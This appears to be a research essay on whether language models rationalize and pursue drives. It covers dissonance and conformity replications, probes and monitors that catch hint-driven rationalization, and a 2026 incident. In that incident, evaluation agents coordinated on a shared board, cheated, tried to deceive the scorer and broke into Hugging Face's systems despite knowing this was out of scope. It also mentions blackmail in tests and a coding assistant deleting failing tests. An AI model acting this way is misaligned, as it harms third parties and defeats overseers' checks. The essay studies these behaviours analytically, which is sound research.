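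"Kernels of Selfhood" concludes that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, but leaves open how closely its behaviour reflects what happens in people. The paper also acknowledges that a favourable essay in the context makes favourable text more likely to follow, whoever chose the topic. This simpler effect probably explains most of the shift in GPT-4o's stated attitudes after it wrote an essay, because about three-quarters of the shift remained when the model had no choice of topic, and people usually change little in that condition.

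*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) argues this point further. It repeats the first experiment in three ways, each time comparing essays written by the model with essays supplied by the user. The ratings moved toward the essay in every case. Nobody needs to justify an essay written by someone else, so dissonance can't explain that shift. But the paper does not repeat the second experiment, which leaves the extra effect of choice unexplained. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and present new data that they believe refute the criticism.

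Prediction alone could account for the effect of choice. Someone who praises Putin on an employer's orders may have any opinion of him, but someone who chose to praise him when they could have criticized him probably likes him more. A network predicting how the writer will rate Putin should therefore predict a warmer rating after a free choice. This prediction doesn't require discomfort or a wish to be consistent. Some psychologists explain the human results similarly, proposing that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior.

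Researchers could test this by showing the model a stranger's essay, saying either that the stranger chose the topic or that an employer imposed it, and asking the model to predict the stranger's rating. If choice also increased the predicted shift by about a third, GPT-4o's behaviour in the original experiment would need no further explanation. The case for something like a self would be stronger if choice made little difference to the predicted rating, because the model would then be treating its own essays differently from a stranger's.

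### Experiments that a model may recognize

The training text also describes famous psychology experiments, so a model may know how a participant is supposed to behave. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested how much this matters. One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of real participants then go along with them.

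Bose gave a line-judging task to three open models, with scripted answers in place of the other group members. Half of the prompts named the Asch experiment, and the other half described an ordinary group task. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, followed the group 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. The two smaller Llama models almost never followed the group in either case. When gpt-oss-120B gave the group's answer, it first stated the correct answer and then overrode it, so it had not misjudged the lines.

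The study also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, which made the task less familiar but kept its structure. Naming the experiment then produced conformity only 39% of the time. The larger Llama model's conformity dropped even more steeply, from 46% with lines to 4% with symbols, when a prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. We would expect this drop if the model had learned a particular scene. Under the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 97% to 86%, which suggests something more general, though the model may only have been following the description.

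Models don't reproduce every human bias found in their training text. People are more likely to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it, and they often justify this by saying they don't want the money to go to waste. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B didn't show this bias at all. Its training text presumably contains many such justifications, but also many warnings against the mistake. Bose tested most of the effects only on this model, so they may not hold for others. Naming an experiment might also work partly by hinting at what to do, rather than by cueing a role.

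A model might recognize familiar plots as well as famous experiments. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the emails reveal an affair, and any reader of thrillers can guess that blackmail comes next. The "desperate" vector that made blackmail more likely also comes from what the network learned about characters in text, so the representation and the model's response to it may both come from familiar stories. A version with the same incentives but an unfamiliar plot would better show what the model does when nothing suggests the ending.

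### Whether imitation defeats the comparison

The argument for dismissing imitated self-justification is that it depends on the wording of the context. A person who wants to smoke still wants to when the conversation changes, but gpt-oss-120B stopped conforming when the prompt left out the experiment's name. If the coding assistant's excuses depended on wording in the same way, its developers might remove them by rewriting a few lines of instructions. The debiasing prompts that Dash and colleagues tried suggest that this may not work, but those prompts left the persona in place.

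Imitated reasons may also have little connection to the answer they accompany. Marks and colleagues describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. Its reasoning correctly confirmed the sum, but its answer began by calling the sum incorrect before correcting itself. A person's motivated reasoning is dangerous because the biased argument helps cause the act. If a model's reasons only imitate what people write before an answer, they need not affect what the model does. Experiments that plant a hidden hint in a question test more directly whether a model's stated reasons influence its answer.

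The opposing argument is that a network can't predict motivated reasoning accurately without learning much of the process behind it. There are too many possible multiplication problems to memorize, so training a network to continue worked solutions to problems like 347 × 28 favours one that can actually multiply. Similarly, a lawyer's closing speech deals with the facts of a new case, and the next argument will be whichever one helps the client most. To predict the speech well, the network has to find that argument, so it needs a procedure for finding reasons that favour a given conclusion, which is most of what motivated reasoning consists of.

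This argument applies more strongly to some kinds of self-justification than to others. Everyday excuses are much less varied than multiplication problems. "I'll start on Monday" and "one more won't hurt" cover many cases, and a network can predict them from the situation without searching for anything. Legal advocacy, negotiation and political argument are more demanding, and a network that could only repeat stock phrases would predict them badly. Models have therefore probably learned to search for favourable reasons mainly where human writers had to do some searching themselves.

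Even if a model really searched for arguments to support a conclusion, that would not mean it wanted the conclusion. A good lawyer can argue for either side and may not care who wins. Imitation can teach a network to argue toward any conclusion, but something else has to set the conclusion and keep it fixed. In people, needs, rewards and memories do this. In a model, an instruction can do it for one context, and training can do it for much longer. In Howe and Carroll's results, Llama seems to have learned how to argue from pre-training and which side to take from reinforcement learning.

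If this is right, imitation makes the comparison with people less direct, but the comparison still holds. An excuse that a model learned from novels can still persuade a reviewer, and a coding assistant that is only portraying a dishonest programmer really does delete the failing test. Developers can change the text a model learns from, a remedy nobody has for people. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pre-training data led to better-behaved assistants, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs led to worse-behaved ones. They also recommend against training a model to claim that it doesn't know something when it isn't allowed to say, because this teaches the network that the Assistant is a liar. By the same logic, rewarding a presentable reason in place of the real one would teach the network that the Assistant rationalizes.

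Imitation also changes which human evidence is relevant. A network learns from what people write about their reasoning, and people often leave out the real causes. For example, rested people explaining what they did while tired tend not to mention the tiredness. A model trained on such accounts will learn the stated reasons instead. Fiction distorts behavior in other ways, since a novelist's embezzler is probably cleverer and more single-minded than most real ones. Where stories and laboratory findings disagree about how people behave when they strongly want something, we should expect a model that imitates people to follow the stories.

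## From biased justification to planning in the service of a drive

Most of the evidence so far concerns how people and models justify a conclusion. Recruitment also requires that a drive direct planning. The coding assistant, for instance, would then look for another way to get a failing test past a reviewer if the first way didn't work.

### From a cue to a planned day

Suppose a man has become addicted to the painkillers he took after a knee operation. In the weakest case, his addiction only makes him respond to a cue. He sees the bottle beside the sink and takes a pill, though he wouldn't have thought of it if the bottle had been in a cupboard. When his wife asks why, he says his knee was bad today. He would have found some reason however his knee felt, so he is justifying a conclusion that was already fixed.

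His wish has more influence when it affects how he examines evidence. He quibbles with every warning sign in a leaflet on addiction, but he accepts at once a colleague's remark that people take these pills for years. This is motivated reasoning in the ordinary sense. It can change what he does next, because he might have asked for help if he had read the leaflet fairly.

Then his doctor refuses to renew the prescription. The man thinks of another doctor and works out what to tell her. He has no habit to rely on here, so he has to find a new way to reach the same goal, which takes memory, imagination and some understanding of other people.

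In the strongest case, a man addicted to a drug arranges whole days around it. He turns down a week's work in another city because he might run out there, leaves his daughter's concert early, and borrows money he can't repay from a friend. This is recruitment in the full sense because the same end directs his plans at home, at work and among friends, and he gives up other things he cares about for it.

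These cases run from weak to strong evidence of recruitment, but a person needn't pass through all of them. An addict with no illusions about the drug, like those Loewenstein describes, can still plan a day around it. A model could weigh evidence unfairly and never plan anything, or plan well for a misaligned end while judging its situation accurately. Biased reasoning in a model is therefore weak evidence about whether a drive could direct its planning.

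### Telling a motive from a cue, a habit or an imitation

Suppose the coding assistant dismisses a failing test as faulty, and the program goes out to customers. A comment in the file might have prompted the dismissal, or training might have given the assistant a habit of dismissing failures regardless of the consequences. The assistant might be portraying a careless programmer. Or it might have a motive, meaning that something in the network favours releasing programs and steers the reasoning toward that result.

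The most informative experiment changes the payoff and keeps the wording the same, as Ditto and Lopez did when they told people different things about what green meant. In most projects, a failing test blocks the release. Researchers could add a project in which the failure permits the release, because the test runs an old attack on the program and fails when the attack no longer works. They would then show the assistant the same failure message in both projects. If it dismissed the message 70% of the time when the failure blocked the release and 65% when the failure permitted it, the payoff would have little influence, and a cue or a habit would be the likely explanation. If the figures were 70% and 10%, something in the network would be tracking what the failure leads to. The assistant has to learn about the payoff from some text, so the researchers can't keep every word the same, but they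 can put that information in an inconspicuous project file, far from the message.

Researchers can test for planning by blocking the assistant's usual route. If the assistant loses permission to alter tests, it should try to alter them again or do nothing if it was acting from mere habit, but look for another way to get the program released if it has a motive. However, a capable model also looks for new ways to do whatever its user has asked, so the researchers should assign a task that the new route wouldn't help with, such as writing a report on the program's condition. If the assistant then found another way to bring about the release, the assignment couldn't explain it.

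Researchers could also reward accuracy, preferably announcing the reward before the assistant sees the evidence, since Tetlock found that the order mattered in people. If the bias disappeared, carelessness or a weak habit would be enough to explain the bias. If it disappeared only on questions that someone could check, the assistant would seem to be considering the risk of being caught. A bias that remained on every question would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a strong habit or from a directional goal that persists alongside the accuracy goal, as in Kunda's account of the people who expected a date.

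Changing the persona helps identify imitation. Researchers might have the model play a fussy auditor while doing the same work. If it stopped dismissing failures, the tendency probably belonged to the character it had been portraying, as the persona selection model would predict. If every character dismissed the same failures, the cause would have to be something the characters share.

Finally, a new copy of the assistant could judge the same test without the earlier conversation or notes. If the dismissals stopped, something in the earlier text had caused them, perhaps a comment or the assistant's own previous claim. If they continued, the cause would be in the weights or the files themselves, and it could be either a want or a habit. A convincing case for a motive needs several of these results together, especially evidence that the dismissals change with the payoff and that the assistant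 finds another way to the same outcome when the first is blocked.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Researchers have mostly studied biased justification, the weak end of the scale, often by giving models hints. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model could justify an answer without mentioning what in the prompt had biased it toward that answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that newer reasoning models also often failed to mention hints that had influenced their answers. Both teams gave models the same questions with and without the biasing material and compared the answers.

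Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used this design in *Catching rationalization in the act* but also looked at activity inside the network. They tested three fairly small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, on four sets of questions about general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. For each question, they hinted at every option in turn. Some hints presented the option as an expert's preference. Others made it look as if the model had already chosen the option, or marked it as correct in a tag like those in computer files.

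They called a response "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option after giving a different answer without the hint, "aligned" if it chose that option either way, and "resistant" if it kept its own answer. The models switched most often when the hint looked like their own earlier answer, and least often when it was in a tag. The models resisted most on algebra, presumably because they could work out the answer, and switched much more on common-sense questions.

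Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether a switch could be predicted before the model began its reasoning. They recorded the model's activations just before that point and trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from them whether it would switch. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded reasoning that contained words such as "hint" or "expert". The probes scored between 65% and 82% on AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen switch above a randomly chosen response of another kind. Guessing would score 50%.

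The researchers also compared their probes with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, that read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. The task was to tell switches from agreements, using only responses that chose the hinted option. Probes that read activations before any reasoning did about as well as the monitor. Probes that read them at the end of the reasoning did better, though only slightly for Llama.

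This suggests that the models were often inclined to follow the hint before they wrote any reasons, which fits defending a fixed answer better than weighing evidence. But a probe could do well on the comparison with the monitor without detecting anything like a wish. It could just detect that the hint conflicts with the answer the model would have given alone, which is the only difference between a switch and an agreement. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes use, or whether those features help cause the switches. Steering experiments could test this, as the ones with the "desperate" vector did for blackmail and cheating.

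In an example using Qwen, the general-knowledge questions and the expert hint, a probe could identify the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end. In the middle, its accuracy fell close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. On Kunda's account, a wanted conclusion guides the search for reasons, so one might expect the probe to detect it during that search. The low accuracy in the middle is mild evidence against such guidance, though the network might have stored the information in a form the probe couldn't read, and this was one combination of model, questions and hint.

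The word "motivated" is disputable here because a switched answer shows that the hint influenced the model, not that the model wanted anything. Following the hint can be the most accurate choice. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 50%, option B 20% and the other two 15% each. An expert who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes fall equally on the other three options, then recommends B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B rises to 75%, so a reasoner who cares only about the truth should switch. The fault is leaving the expert out of the explanation, which makes this rationalization, in the sense used here, but not necessarily motivated reasoning. When the hint looks like the model's own earlier answer and the user asks it to explain its reasoning, the model may take this as a request to defend that answer.

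The experiments never changed what an answer was worth to the model, blocked a route to a goal or assigned a different persona. They did include a kind of fresh context, since the model also answered each question without the hint. A response is defined as "motivated" only if its bias disappears without the hint, so the hint is a cue, unlike the preference that Howe and Carroll trained into Llama, which persisted across contexts. Mirtaheri and Belkin have shown that a written explanation can conceal what influenced an answer, but evidence that a drive recruits planning has to come from situations in which a model can act.

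### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation in which tens of thousands of AI agents worked on separate tasks, some of them impossible. Many agents began communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices, where they investigated for six days in total. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

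The agents appeared to be after a passing score. They soon found a way to get the answers without doing the tasks, but they concluded from a paper about the evaluation that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

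METR used AI agents to label the reasons that 100 participants gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per participant. According to the labels, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, while 21 wanted to help other agents. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, but METR notes that these motives were often hard to separate and that it hadn't checked the labels in detail. OpenAI's technical report says instead that the agents were trying to find solutions. A writer for Platformer said the investigation had corrected his earlier account of why the agents attacked.

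The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it was social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The agents in this case plainly looked for new means when one was blocked. When they thought the scorer would reject their answers, they split into groups and tried several other approaches at once. The effort also continued across contexts, because the board served as a shared memory and agents that were running out of time passed their notes to others. Some agents volunteered to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Many of these volunteers thought their tasks were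 already lost, and at least one agent called off an experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others.

There was less sign of motivated belief. The agents' most consequential mistake was thinking that their cheat would fail, an unwelcome conclusion. If they had believed what suited them, they would have handed in their answers on the first day. Some did pursue a hopeful idea that Hugging Face's systems might help run their tasks, and METR couldn't determine whether they had good grounds for it. Overall, the agents resemble Loewenstein's addicts more than the smoker who finds fault with the research. They saw fairly clearly that they were doing something their instructions didn't allow, and planned how to do it anyway.

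METR could infer much less about why the agents had this aim. It had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. The agents' written reasons may also have been incomplete, although the agents spent days working on the scorer, which is better evidence for those reasons than words alone. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover both. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

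### A drive, a task or a crowd

One reading is that training had given the models a drive to get passing scores, and that they used their general ability to plan to satisfy it. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in training that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Cheating of this kind and probing the surrounding systems for weaknesses both became more common during the training that led to the main model.

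Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that rewarded habits don't fully explain the attack on Hugging Face. Patel compared a learned attraction to the internet to a nicotine addict's urge to go out for a smoke, and Cotra called that sort of inclination a "tic". She thought training had probably reinforced some of the agents' behaviour directly, such as using message boards, but it couldn't have reinforced the whole plan because they had never attacked Hugging Face in training. She compared the agents to people, who have inborn desires and a general ability to plan that they can use for something as new as becoming a senator.

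That comparison is close to recruitment, and it is the best evidence yet that a model can use long, inventive planning to pursue an unwanted aim. It is weaker evidence that the aim was a separate drive inside an otherwise cooperative model, because getting a passing score was also part of the agents' assignment.

Perhaps the agents were simply pursuing their task too hard. In *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, the blogger dbreunig (2026) argues that news coverage exaggerated the models' agency and played down the people who trained and tested them, and that AI companies deliberately build the abilities that made the attack possible. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". Task difficulty also mattered. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, but 93%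 of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to take part the longer they reasoned.

This explains the agents' persistence better than it explains their goal. They had been told to solve each task in one specified way and that any other way would fail. An agent devoted to the task as its developers intended would have reported that it could not be solved that way. These agents tried to deceive the check they expected to enforce the rule, so they were putting the score ahead of the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

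The agents may also have copied one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many took up work that was already under way without much thought about whether it would help them, and one justified continuing partly by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. An agent that joined for this reason could easily have written afterwards that it was interested in the scorer.

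Copying can't explain how the effort began, because the agent that set up the main board didn't know about an earlier one that other agents were already using. Nearly all the agents could also have taken part without copying each other, because they were nearly all instances of one model with similar instructions. Patel remarked that they were in effect one person, so their number adds little to the evidence about motive.

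The most plausible account combines these readings. Training had rewarded cheating and persistence, impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to use both, and the board then drew in many agents that might not have attacked anything alone. It is still uncertain how much the behaviour depended on its setting. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The new setting might have suppressed the aim or only outweighed it, and we can't tell which from this figure alone.

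Cotra suggested repeating the evaluation with different kinds of impossible task. She doubted that the hacking theme was to blame, since OpenAI had described an agent that also broke out of its restrictions when a tool it needed for a biology task was missing. It would also help to use tasks that an agent can complete but whose scorer rejects the correct solution. An agent pursuing the task would probably hand in its work and report the fault, while one pursuing the score would probably tamper with the scorer. Researchers could run some agents alone and others with a message board to measure how much the group contributed. The main model is no longer available, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, so they could begin with that model.
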